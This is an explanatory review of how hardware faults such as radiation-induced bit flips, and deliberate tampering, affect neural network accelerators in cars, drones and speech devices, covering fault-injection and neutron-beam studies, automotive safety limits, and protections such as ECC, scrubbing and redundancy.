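# Hardware vulnerabilities in deep learning processors for driving, speech recognition and drones

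## How neural network chips compute and how they go wrong

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives mostly right answers on examples. Running the trained network on new input is called inference. Cars, voice-controlled devices and drones do inference on board, often many times a second. General-purpose processors are too slow or use too much power for most of this work, so manufacturers use accelerators, which are processors, or parts of processors, that do neural network arithmetic quickly and with little energy.

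Like any electronic circuit, an accelerator can compute wrong answers. A particle of radiation can turn a stored 0 into a 1, a low supply voltage can make a signal arrive too late, and the design may contain a mistake. People can also cause such faults deliberately, alter the circuit before the chip leaves the factory, or measure the chip's power use to learn what it is computing. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a literature review from the Politecnico di Milano, distinguishes hardware problems from problems in the software and input data. Deceptive inputs, such as altered road signs or doctored sounds, are a separate problem because they cause errors even when the hardware works correctly.

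### From a camera frame to an answer

Tesla's FSD chip, the processor in the company's driving computer from 2019, is a well-documented example. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues of Tesla described it at the Hot Chips conference that year, and WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* follows the data through it step by step. The chip contains two identical accelerators, each with 32 MB of memory of its own. The network's program and weights start out in external memory, on separate chips, and move into this on-chip memory before the work begins. The camera frame joins them there as a grid of numbers. (A speech device typically first turns an audio clip into a similar grid, with time along one side and pitch along the other, and from there the steps are much the same.)

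In every clock cycle, the accelerator can read up to 256 bytes of image data and 128 bytes of weights into small buffers beside its 9,216 arithmetic units, which are arranged in 96 rows and 96 columns. Each unit multiplies an 8-bit input by an 8-bit weight and adds the product to a running total. The total needs more than 8 bits, so the adder is wider, at 32 bits according to WikiChip Fuse or 30 according to Tesla's slides. At a clock speed of 2 GHz, the units perform about 37 trillion operations a second, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The design concentrates on multiply-adds because they make up nearly all the work, accounting for 99.7% of the operations in the example network on Tesla's slides.

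What the array computes is a long list of weighted sums:

y = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

The a's are activations, which are the pixels at first and later the numbers that the network computes from them. The w's are weights, and b is another learned number, the bias. In the typical 8-bit accelerator described by Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, the hardware then divides y by a power of two, rounds it, and limits it to the range from −128 to 127 so that it fits into 8 bits again. Next, the hardware applies a simple function, very often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Some layers also do pooling, which keeps only the largest number (or the average) of each small block. The results become the input of the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the answer with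 the highest score is the classification.

In a car, other software then uses the network's output. *Moving Forward* (Wang, Maleki and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual modular arrangement, in which perception finds the obstacles and traffic lights, prediction forecasts where the obstacles will move, planning picks a path, and control operates the steering and brakes. An error in perception passes to all the later stages as if it were correct. Many newer systems replace these stages with a single large network, which leaves fewer intermediate results to check.

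### FPGAs, ASICs and 8-bit numbers

Tesla's chip is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which means its circuit is fixed when it is made. The alternative is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which consists of many small logic blocks and a network of wires between them. A configuration file sets what each block computes and which wires connect, so engineers can load a new file to get a different accelerator on the same chip. However, a bit flip in the configuration memory alters the circuit itself, a kind of fault that an ASIC does not have. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of a commercial ASIC accelerator, warns that fault rates from FPGA experiments do not carry over directly to ASICs.

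ASICs are the most energy-efficient option. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2022), they improve work per watt by 100 to 1,000 times or more for suitable programs, compared with roughly 10 times for graphics processors. But they are inflexible. Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance* that the ASICs available for very small drones speed up only parts of the flying task and still need another processor. Their own drone uses a programmable multi-core chip instead, so FPGAs and ASICs are not the only options.

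Energy also explains why the chips use 8-bit numbers. By the Stanford slides' rough figures, an integer operation uses about 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) and a floating-point operation about 20. Reading 64 bits takes about 26 picojoules from a small memory on the chip and about 1,200 from external memory. Those 64 bits hold two 32-bit weights or eight 8-bit ones, so fetching a weight from external memory takes about 600 picojoules at 32 bits and 150 at 8 bits. Palm-sized drones have little power to spare. Niculescu and colleagues put their total at a few watts, with 5–15% of that for computing. *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026) describes a 27-gram drone whose processor averages 60 milliwatts and includes a network accelerator that handles only integers. Tesla converts its networks to 8 bits before sending them to customers' cars.

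The saving depends on whether the processor has circuits that suit the format. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one image classifier on several processors. The 8-bit version was up to 2.1 times faster than the 32-bit one on cores with the right instructions, but up to 1.76 times slower on cores without them.

### What one flipped bit does

An 8-bit weight of 5 is 00000101 in binary. The rightmost bit is worth 1, the next 2, then 4 and so on up to 64, while the leftmost bit is worth −128, which is how the format represents negative numbers. Flipping a single bit can therefore change the weight by 1 or by 128. Suppose that the activation belonging to this weight is 20, that the whole sum should come to 1,000, and that the accelerator then divides by 32, rounds and applies ReLU:

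| Bit that flips | Stored bits | Weight | Weight × 20 | Whole sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00000101 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 31 |
| worth 1 | 00000100 | 4 | 80 | 980 | 31 |
| worth 64 | 01000101 | 69 | 1,380 | 2,280 | 71 |
| worth −128 | 10000101 | −123 | −2,460 | −1,560 | 0 |

Rounding removes the smallest flip. The other two survive rounding but may still do no harm. If pooling follows, a wrong 0 matters only if the correct 31 would have been the largest number in its block. In the next layer, the wrong number is one of hundreds or thousands of terms in each sum. The final answer depends only on the order of the scores, so a network that gives "pedestrian" 90 and "cyclist" 40 still answers "pedestrian" if the fault changes the scores to 84 and 47.

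A single bit flip can change a floating-point number enormously. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its size is the fraction part times 2 to the power of (exponent − 127). For 0.5, the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Any sum that includes such a term is meaningless. Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues report in *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware* that radiation faults in floating-point networks can drive values to infinity or "not a number". A single bit flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, so the 8-bit format, chosen to save energy, also limits the damage.

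An 8-bit accelerator is most vulnerable to bit flips in its 32-bit accumulator, which holds the running total. Jonckers and colleagues measured this in a simulation of the circuit. They ran a network once without faults, then many times with one bit flipped in a random register at a random moment, and compared the outputs. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the classification. Flips in the accumulator changed it in up to about 25% of cases for a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. The highest rate was about 2.5% for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the same digits, and 30% for a LeNet that classifies small colour photographs.

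They suggest that LeNet has more redundancy than the simple network, and that the photograph task leaves thinner margins between the scores, since that network is right only 70.8% of the time even without faults. This is plausible, but three small networks cannot prove it. The spread is the more useful result, because it shows that the same chip with the same fault can be ten times more likely to give a wrong answer with one network than with another. A figure for the chip alone is therefore not very informative.

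A network that tolerates single bit flips can still lose accuracy when flips keep occurring. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review by Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), cites an experiment on an FPGA accelerator in which disturbing about 0.1% of clock cycles was enough to lower accuracy significantly.

### Kinds of fault

How long a fault lasts often matters more than how large it is. Bit flips in activations are brief faults, because the next input replaces these numbers. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of fault-tolerant accelerators, attributes these flips to noisy wiring, voltage dips and electromagnetic interference. At 30 frames a second, a corrupted frame is gone after 33 milliseconds. A flip in a stored weight is persistent. Inference accelerators only read their weights, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a corrupted weight enters every later computation that uses it until something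 reloads the correct value. Brief and persistent faults are both called soft errors because the circuit itself is undamaged. A permanent fault is damage to the circuit, for example from ageing, and may leave a bit stuck at 0 whatever the processor writes there.

All of these can affect one chip but not another of the same design. A design defect is present in every chip of that design from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions for it arise. The car industry calls the first kind random hardware failures and the second systematic failures. A manufacturer can estimate the rate of random failures and add spare parts to guard against them, but a spare part of the same design doesn't protect against a design defect because it has the same defect.

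Some faults make the program crash or hang, and a simple timer can detect this and restart it. Others let the computation finish normally but with a wrong result, which engineers call silent data corruption. Gnad and colleagues, who placed graphics processors in neutron beams, divide silent corruption into tolerable cases, where the output numbers differ but the answer is the same, and critical cases, where the classification or detection changes. Critical silent errors are the main danger for a driving computer, although a restart in the middle of a flight is also dangerous for a drone.

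### Who can reach the chip

Causing faults deliberately requires access to the device, and someone who physically has it has the widest choice of attacks. Lee and colleagues list attackers who cool the external memory and read it after the power goes off, tap the wires between memory and accelerator, disturb the supply voltage or the clock, fire electromagnetic pulses or lasers at the chip, or record its power use as a side channel, a physical trace that reveals information about the computation. Physical access is common with cars and drones, since owners, garages, thieves and anyone who picks up a downed drone all have it.

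Some attackers need no physical contact because they share hardware with the victim. If two users have circuits on one FPGA, both circuits draw on the same power supply. One circuit can suddenly draw a large current, causing a voltage dip that makes the other produce wrong results. A circuit that measures the voltage can also be used to spy on the other user. Lee and colleagues describe these attacks for FPGAs that cloud companies rent out. A block from an outside supplier on a drone's FPGA could attack in the same way. Sharing external memory can also be enough, because the Rowhammer technique flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading nearby rows.

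Attackers can tamper with a chip through its supply chain, before the device exists. Chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms and send their designs to outside factories, and someone at either point can add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit. A Trojan usually stays inactive until a rare trigger occurs, so ordinary tests after manufacture are unlikely to activate it.

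The masking that limits radiation errors also limits attacks. One flipped key bit ruins a cipher's output, but a neural network tolerates most random flips, so Lee and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to calculate which bits matter. That often requires knowing the network's weights. Spying on these chips is also harder than spying on a simple processor, because thousands of multiplications run at once and their power use blends together.

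### Failure rates, safety levels and protection

Engineers state failure rates in FIT, short for failures in time: the expected number of failures in one billion hours of operation. A part with 10 FIT fails on average once in 100 million hours, or some 11,400 years. In a large fleet that is less remote than it sounds. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year add up to 400 million hours, so about four such failures a year. (Since FIT counts hours, turning it into errors per inference also takes the speed of the chip.)

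A raw FIT figure includes harmless faults. Texas Instruments (2021) reports a raw rate of 19.31 FIT for one of its car chips, which is not an accelerator. Only 1.20 FIT comes from transient faults, and the rest comes from permanent failures of the silicon or the package. After accounting for the chip's protections and excluding harmless faults, the company calculates a rate of 3.67 FIT for failures that could defeat a safety function.

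ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, limits such figures by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, the target for dangerous random failures is below 10 FIT at ASIL D and below 100 FIT at ASIL C. The 100 FIT target is only recommended at ASIL B, and ASIL A has no target. These limits apply to a whole safety-related system, of which the accelerator is one part.

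The hardware part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) applies to both ASICs and FPGAs. Manufacturers have to specify how the hardware will detect, signal and control failures, and how fast. They then calculate two metrics of how well the design handles random faults. One covers single faults that are dangerous by themselves. The other covers latent faults, which do harm only in combination with other faults. The chipmaker Renesas gives the example of a clock monitor that fails unnoticed before the clock itself fails. At ASIL D, the design should catch more than 90% of latent faults. Manufacturers also have to show that the remaining risk is low enough, either with an overall failure rate or by assessing each cause separately.

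The standard explicitly excludes nominal performance, so it does not cover a network that mistakes a lorry for sky while running on a fault-free chip. A failure rate is also of little use against attackers, who do not strike at random. A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

Memory usually relies on an error-correcting code (ECC) for protection. The memory stores a few check bits with each group of data bits. The hardware recomputes the check bits when it reads the group, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit flipped. The common version corrects one flip per group and detects two. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a different defence, notes that tolerating more flips takes more check bits. This favours an attacker who can flip several bits in a group.

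ECC does not protect against faults in the arithmetic units, and the neutron-beam results of Gnad and colleagues show how much this can matter. On an older NVIDIA graphics processor running the object detector YOLOv1, ECC cut silent errors to about a fifth, but 61.1% of the remaining errors were critical, compared with 8.0% without ECC. For every 100 silent errors without ECC, 8 were critical; with ECC, about 20 errors remained, 12 of them critical. Because these figures are rounded, the safest reading is that ECC removed mostly harmless errors and did not reduce the critical ones. On a newer processor running a different kind of network, ECC cut critical errors from about 8 to 1. Crashes became more frequent in every case, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4. One likely reason is that a processor has to stop when it detects an error it cannot repair.

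Redundancy means doing the same work more than once. Comparing the results of two copies can reveal an error, and a majority vote among three also allows the system to keep running. Tesla's computer has two FSD chips with separate power supplies. Identical copies protect well against random faults, which are unlikely to affect both chips in the same way at the same time. They do not help if both chips have the same design defect or load the same corrupted weights, because both then produce the same wrong answer.

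Using two different kinds of chip would avoid a shared defect, but with 8-bit numbers the two can disagree even when both are working properly. Shin gave pairs of processors the same 8-bit image classifier and the same 1,000 images. Processors that used the same arithmetic routines agreed on all 1,000. Those with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965, because they round differently when they scale the sums back to 8 bits. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, every pair Shin measured agreed completely. The overall accuracy hardly changes, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem, but a safety circuit that required identical answers would raise an alarm on about 4% of images with nothing broken. Shin also tried restricting the scale factors to powers of two, which had worked between two routines on a single graphics processor. On the one pair of processors he tried it on, agreement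 fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the factors were rounded. He tested only one unit of each device.

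## Radiation faults in neural networks built on FPGAs

Neutrons from cosmic rays constantly reach the ground, and occasionally one flips a bit in a chip. Most FPGAs store their configuration in SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for data. A flipped bit there can change the circuit itself, which cannot happen in an ASIC.

An FPGA's logic blocks consist largely of lookup tables, which store one output bit for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs stores four bits, and the bits 0, 0, 0, 1 make it an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a neutron flips the second bit to 1, the output always equals the second input. Other configuration bits control the wiring, and a flip there can cut a connection or join two signals.

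The fault lasts until something rewrites the configuration. An SRAM-based FPGA loads its configuration afresh at every power-up, so a restart clears the fault, but until then every inference runs through the altered circuit. Not every answer will be wrong, since the broken AND gate still gives the right output for three of the four input combinations. (An attacker can change the circuit in the same way, without any radiation, by tampering with the configuration file.)

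### Neutron-beam tests

At sea level, only about 13 neutrons an hour pass through each square centimetre, so waiting for natural strikes would take far too long. Researchers instead put the chip in a neutron beam, such as the one at Los Alamos in the United States or ChipIR in Britain. The energies resemble those of atmospheric neutrons, but the beams are roughly 100 million times as intense. The error rate then follows from a simple formula:

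FIT = (errors ÷ neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10⁹

The cross section is the number of errors divided by the number of neutrons. The neutron rate of 13 applies at sea level; in Denver, 1,600 metres up, the rate is nearly four times as high. The formula works only if each error comes from a single strike, as it would in normal use. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore kept their tests below one error per 1,000 runs. The method's main weakness, they point out, is that a beam hits the whole chip and researchers see only the wrong output, not where the fault began.

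Fabiano Libano, Paolo Rech and co-workers ran a series of such tests on FPGA neural networks between 2018 and 2021. The last, reported in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (2021), used a Zynq-7000, a Xilinx chip that combines an FPGA with Arm processor cores. They built three versions of a small network that reads handwritten digits, each with a different number format and 95% accuracy. The Arm cores fed the network 100 images that it classifies correctly without faults and checked its ten output scores. Together with tests on a second chip, the experiment took 64 hours and delivered as many neutrons as would arrive in about 3 million years at sea level.

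Whenever an output was wrong, the Arm cores ran the same image again, and the second result was also wrong every time, as would be expected if the strikes had altered the circuit. Running each inference twice on the same FPGA would therefore not have exposed any of these errors.

The number format made a large difference. In the table, the 32-bit version's circuit size and number of errors both count as 100, and the last column multiplies the two before it:

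| Number format | Circuit size | Output errors | Share that changed the answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 100 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| 16-bit floating point | about 60 | 78 | 18% | 14 |
| 8-bit integer | 36 | 28 | 15% | 4 |

The 16-bit version had fewer errors than the 32-bit one but about twice as many wrong answers. Libano and colleagues attribute this to the format, because the sign and exponent, where a bit flip does most damage, take up 6 of the 16 bits in the smaller format but 9 of the 32 in the larger. Errors in the 8-bit integer version still changed the answer twice as often as errors in the 32-bit version, even though integers have no exponent. This is probably because an 8-bit number also lacks the many fraction bits in which a flip hardly matters. The 8-bit format therefore helps on an FPGA mainly because it needs a smaller circuit, which has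 fewer configuration bits for radiation to hit.

In absolute terms, the error rates are low. At sea level, the 32-bit version would complete 0.61 × 10¹⁵ runs between errors, according to Libano and colleagues. Each run took at most 350 microseconds, so the rate is at least 17 FIT, including a little over 1 FIT for wrong answers. The 8-bit version has a rate of about 5 FIT, including 0.7 FIT for wrong answers. For comparison, the strictest automotive level allows less than 10 FIT for a whole safety-related system. But this network is tiny, and Libano and colleagues warn that more complex ones may behave differently.

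Error rates grow with the size of the circuit. On the second chip, a newer Zynq UltraScale+, the team compared a minimal 8-bit design, with one processing element per layer, with a fully parallel one that nearly filled the FPGA. The parallel design used 130 times the resources and had 133 times the cross section. (The newer chip itself was about ten times less sensitive than the older one running the same circuit.)

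Libano and colleagues nevertheless recommend making accelerators as parallel as possible, because the large parallel design was over 1,000 times faster and so completed over seven times as many runs between errors. This reasoning holds for a chip that runs continuously. But a car's camera delivers perhaps 30 frames a second however fast the accelerator is, and the configuration memory stays exposed to radiation between frames, so the parallel design would fail 133 times as often per hour of driving.

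### How much radiation matters beside ordinary mistakes

Neural networks also make mistakes on healthy chips. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, combined the two sources of error in one formula. If a is the network's accuracy and r is the expected number of radiation errors per run, the average number of correct runs between failures is

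a ÷ (1 − a + r)

For their digit network, a was 0.93 and r at sea level was around 10⁻²⁰, so the network made a mistake every 13 or 14 images and radiation caused practically none of them. They conclude that inaccuracy is the much bigger problem, and it does cause far more errors. But the formula treats a fault as one bad run, whereas a configuration fault left unrepaired for an hour can affect 108,000 frames at 30 frames a second. Ordinary mistakes are often scattered, and software that processes the output can smooth over a single bad frame, but it cannot do so if the network gets the same kind of object wrong in every frame.

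The same paper tested a more extreme way to shrink the circuit, reducing the weights in the convolutional layers to −1 or 1. The team injected about 11 million faults into the configuration memory of two designs and estimated that the reduced version had a 39% smaller cross section. However, 38% of its errors changed the answer, compared with 26% for the original, so the rate of wrong answers fell by only about a tenth. Accuracy without faults also dropped, from 93% to 88%. *On the Reliability of Linear Regression and Pattern Recognition Feedforward Artificial Neural Networks* (Libano, Rech and colleagues, 2018) reported an earlier test with a beam of heavy ions, in which about 30% of errors were harmful. Results for small networks range from 7% to 38%, so designers cannot safely rely on a standard figure.

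### An FPGA that keeps its configuration

Some FPGAs store their configuration in flash memory, which neutrons do not upset in this way. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) used one of these, a Microchip PolarFire, to see what goes wrong when the circuit stays intact. They ran ODIN on it, a processor for spiking networks, in which artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses. ODIN can keep adjusting its weights while it works, and it classified handwritten digits with about 82% accuracy.

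With this learning switched off, 492 bits flipped in the weight memory during about seven hours in the beam, which the formula above converts to 54 FIT at sea level. The digit task used only about 4% of the memory, so the rate for the bits it used is about 2 FIT. Accuracy stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes, but it collapsed suddenly in two of six runs that lasted about four hours each with learning on. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that faults outside the weight memory, which they did not track, caused the collapses. The six runs together delivered about 3.5 million years' worth of natural neutrons, so such a collapse would be very rare on the ground.

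Learning may also repair the network, because it keeps overwriting damaged weights. In simulations based on the measured flip rate, it tended to slow the loss of accuracy over long periods. Learning required 21% more lookup tables but no extra memory, whereas keeping three copies of the memory would have increased it from 36 to 108 KB. The team had no beam time left for long runs without learning, so the benefit has been shown only in simulation.

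### Faults in chosen multipliers

Engineers have to place faults themselves to find out which parts of an accelerator matter most. Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina did this in *Late Breaking Result* (2025) with NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA accelerator intended mainly for ASICs. They loaded a version with 64 multipliers onto a Zynq UltraScale+ and added a circuit that replaces the output of any chosen multiplier with a fixed value. The accelerator ran ResNet-18, a much larger network than the digit readers, on small colour photographs and classified 75.5% of them correctly without faults.

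The team first replaced the outputs of randomly chosen multipliers with 0, 1 or −1, in 210 trials. Accuracy fell noticeably as more multipliers were affected, whichever value they used. They then disturbed one multiplier at a time. Faults in some positions reduced accuracy more than in others, without a clear pattern, and the worst position was the last multiplier in one of the eight groups. A designer could not have guessed this from the layout, so there is good reason to test every position.

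A stuck multiplier is more serious than a single flipped activation because every layer uses the same 64 multipliers, so the fault enters the calculation repeatedly for each image. The test may still understate the danger because all three substitute values are close to zero, while the product of two 8-bit numbers can be as large as 16,384. A configuration fault that forced a high bit to 1 could add a large error to many sums.

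Emulation on an FPGA also speeds up such searches. The system processed 217 images a second, whereas a software simulator that Masar and colleagues used for comparison ran 5.8 simulations a second and covered only two layers.

### Rewriting the configuration

An FPGA can repair its configuration without stopping, through a process called scrubbing. A small controller reads the configuration memory piece by piece, checks each piece against an error-correcting code or a protected copy, and rewrites any that are wrong. The Zynq chips have internal ports for scrubbing, and Libano's team used the same ports to inject faults.

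Scrubbing uses some power and circuitry, and a fault persists until the next pass reaches it. If one pass takes a second, a fault lasts half a second on average, or about 15 frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second. Scrubbing also does not correct wrong numbers that the faulty circuit has already written to memory. Stored weights and other working data need separate protection.

How urgent the problem is depends on where the chip operates. Libano and colleagues cite a Xilinx figure of 2.67 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² for the cross section of one configuration bit in the UltraScale+. At sea level, a memory of 39 million such bits would have one flip in about 840 years. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have around 54 flips a year in total, most of them harmless. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day for low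 Earth orbit, or one flip every 51 days in a memory of that size. The comparison is rough because memories vary in sensitivity, but a satellite clearly needs a way to repair flipped bits.

Scrubbing does not show whether a particular answer is wrong. RePAIR, an FPGA platform by Cora, Vacca and colleagues, can check the arithmetic during inference with checksums. Such methods typically give a matrix an extra row, which is the sum of all its other rows. After the multiplication, this row of the result must equal the sum of the other rows, and a mismatch points to a fault. RePAIR's check adds three clock cycles to each matrix multiplication.

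### Three copies and a vote

Triple redundancy uses three copies and a voter that passes on the majority result, so the output stays correct while one copy is faulty. It works best with scrubbing, which repairs a broken copy before a second one fails. If each copy fails λ times an hour and is scrubbed every T hours, two copies will fail in the same interval about 3λ²T times an hour. For λ = 20 FIT and hourly scrubbing, that is roughly a millionth of a FIT.

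Measured results fall well short of this. In *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019) triplicated a network that identifies iris species and has only 19 weights. This cut the error rate in a neutron beam by about 85% and required around 200% more circuitry. Moving the voter from the FPGA to the Arm processor barely changed the total error rate, so the voter was probably not the main source of the remaining errors. Shared inputs and wiring are possible causes. Another is that bit flips accumulate much faster in a beam than outside it, which makes failures in two copies more likely.

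Triplicating only the most vulnerable layer takes less circuitry. For the iris network, this added 45% more circuitry and cut errors by 64%. Libano and colleagues could not fit three copies of their digit network on the chip, so they triplicated just the last layer, which their injection tests had shown to be the most sensitive. This masked around 40% of faults with 8% more circuitry, and they present it as the more efficient choice, but errors that changed the answer fell by only 14%. The protection removed mostly harmless errors, as did ECC on the older of the graphics processors that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested.

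### Two copies and a second attempt

Safe-NEureka, a satellite accelerator designed by Tedeschi and colleagues, is an ASIC design with 16 processing elements. It avoids most of the overhead of extra copies by using its existing hardware in two ways. For work that tolerates errors, such as finding clouds in images, all 16 elements process different data. For critical work, such as avoiding collisions, two groups of eight do the same calculation one clock cycle apart, which makes a single disturbance less likely to cause the same error in both. A checker compares the results, and if they differ, the accelerator repeats that part of the calculation.

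These changes add 15% to the accelerator's area. In the safe mode, calculations take 70–90% longer than on the original design and use 88–123% more energy. In the fast mode, most layers take about 5% longer. The controller, which directs all the processing elements, is always triplicated. This more than triples its size, but it is still only about a tenth of the accelerator. Leaving it unprotected would be risky because faults there mostly produced wrong results rather than hangs. For example, a corrupted counter could end a loop too early, and a simple timer would not detect this.

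Tedeschi and colleagues tested the finished design in simulation, with 100,000 single faults per scenario. Without protection, 6.5–7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result. In the safe mode, failures fell to 0.20–0.25%, and the accelerator corrected every error it detected. A small part of the remaining failures were hangs, and the rest came from faults in the voters and the ECC logic. A voter combines three signals into one, so a fault at that point leaves no second copy to compare. The designers suggest building these few parts from sturdier circuits.

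In an ASIC, the second attempt works because a brief fault has usually passed by then. On an SRAM-based FPGA with a configuration fault, the altered half would produce the same wrong result again, so the two halves' results would still differ. An FPGA version would have to rewrite its configuration before retrying, or include a third copy so that a majority vote could override the faulty one.

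## Soft errors in an Arm accelerator that runs speech recognition

Arm's Ethos-U55 is a small neural network accelerator for low-power devices. Arm licenses the design, and other companies build it into their own chips as a fixed circuit. Alif Semiconductor uses it in chips for wearables, security cameras and medical devices, and NXP has put Ethos accelerators in processors for driver-monitoring systems. Radiation cannot rewire a fixed circuit as it can an FPGA, so a flipped bit usually corrupts part of one inference and does not affect the next.

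In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) asked how often such flips would lead to a wrong answer and whether the rate is low enough for ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level. They concluded that the rate is too high in all four sizes of the accelerator they tested. Their ranking of the chip's parts by sensitivity is well supported, but their conclusion about ASIL D is much less certain because it depends on several assumptions that are inconsistent with each other.

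### Putting faults into a circuit design

Li, Hari and colleagues began this line of research with *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017). They had no access to any accelerator's detailed design, so they modified a software simulator and matched each line of its code to the hardware that would carry it out. They ran four image networks many times, flipping one bit per run.

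Li and colleagues found that a bit flip does the most harm when it pushes a number far outside its normal range. They compared two 32-bit formats. The first has 21 bits for the whole-number part and can represent values up to about two million, while the second has five and can represent values up to about 32. In one network, flipping the same high bit changed the answer in 26.65% of cases with the first format and 0.22% with the second.

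Li and colleagues also found that errors in memory cause more failures than errors in the arithmetic units. A corrupted value in a buffer may be read many times, whereas one in an arithmetic unit is used only once. In a scaled-up model of the research accelerator Eyeriss, the small memories that hold weights contributed 3.9 FIT (failures per billion hours) for one network, about 1,000 times as much as the arithmetic units. The study left out the control circuits, reasoning that the main processor does most of the scheduling.

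Engineers call the share of flips that matter the architectural vulnerability factor. For an ordinary processor, a bit in a given clock cycle scores 1 if flipping it would make the program's result wrong and 0 if it would not. The factor is the average over all bits and cycles, so a register that is mostly idle has a factor near 0. With a neural network, the same flip may spoil the answer for some inputs and not for others. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, therefore allow any value from 0 to 1 and calculate the accuracy to expect after a fault as

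expected accuracy = Σ p(j) × A(j)

Here p(j) is the probability that the fault hits item j, such as one weight, and A(j) is the network's accuracy when that item is corrupted.

Tools that flip bits only in the network's software can get both terms wrong. They treat all weights and activations as equally likely to be hit, but values in a slow layer stay in the hardware longer. In two small digit-reading networks, values in the last layer were about 100 times less likely to be hit than those in earlier layers. The tools also apply a flipped weight to every output that depends on it, whereas the chip may use the corrupted copy for only a few multiplications before loading another. They cannot flip bits in control circuits, which have no counterpart in the network's software. For these reasons, they underestimate the loss of accuracy.

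The team could avoid these problems for the Ethos-U55 because Arm gave them its register-transfer-level design, which specifies every flip-flop, a cell that stores one bit between clock cycles. In each run, a tool chose a flip-flop and a clock cycle, flipped the bit, let the network finish and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. The team injected over 2 million faults for each network, for a margin of error below 1%. In *When zero becomes one*, an article for Arm, Pickard (2024) puts the whole project at six to seven billion bit flips.

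The tests left out the larger memories, on the assumption that ECC or a simpler check protects them. Since Li and colleagues found buffers to be the most vulnerable part, the results apply only to chips with this protection.

### The most sensitive parts

The team tested versions of the accelerator with 32, 64, 128 and 256 multiply-and-add units. They used three networks: CifarNet, which classifies small photographs and has 1.1 million weights; ResNet-18, which recognises 1,000 kinds of object and has 11.2 million weights; and Wav2Letter, which recognises speech and has 23 million weights. They tested Wav2Letter on audiobook recordings. Larger versions generally had higher error rates. On every version, CifarNet had the lowest rate and Wav2Letter the highest.

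The speech network's higher error rate may reflect its size rather than its task. The networks rank in the same order by size as by error rate, and the study counts errors per inference. A larger network usually needs more clock cycles, which gives radiation more time to cause a fault. Dividing each network's error rate by its running time would separate this effect from any effect of the task. Even then, one speech network would be too few to show that speech recognition is generally more fragile than image recognition.

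The size of a unit on the chip did not predict its sensitivity to soft errors. The traversal unit was the most sensitive. It is the part of the controller that determines which data the multipliers receive and in what order. The weight decoder, which fetches the weights and passes them to the multipliers, was also among the most sensitive. The output unit is about as large as the traversal unit but caused far fewer errors, because functions such as ReLU mask many of its faults. The unit that moves data to and from external memory is twice as large as the weight decoder but about equally sensitive, because it is idle much of the time.

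Abhishek Tyagi, the lead author, told Pickard that faults in some blocks could produce errors 30–40% of the time, while the configuration registers work fine in 99.99% of cases. He said the block that supplies the weights most needs protection, because the multipliers use each weight several times.

The result for the traversal unit is the study's most useful addition to the earlier work. Li and colleagues had excluded control circuits, and the Thales paper assumed that faults in the main control circuits generally crash the accelerator. On the Ethos-U55, faults in the traversal unit often let the inference finish with a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a crash. Tedeschi and colleagues found the same with faults in the controller of the satellite accelerator they tested.

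The systolic-array study by Jonckers and colleagues found the 32-bit accumulators most vulnerable. This is consistent with the findings above because the study covered only the registers that data passes through. It gives two reasons for this result. A 32-bit register can hold a much larger error than an 8-bit one, and the accumulator keeps its running total for many cycles, so a flip has more time to occur.

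Jonckers and colleagues also found that a bit flip in the 32-bit registers inside the array did less harm in larger arrays. But the larger Ethos-U55 versions had higher error rates, probably because they have more flip-flops where errors can occur.

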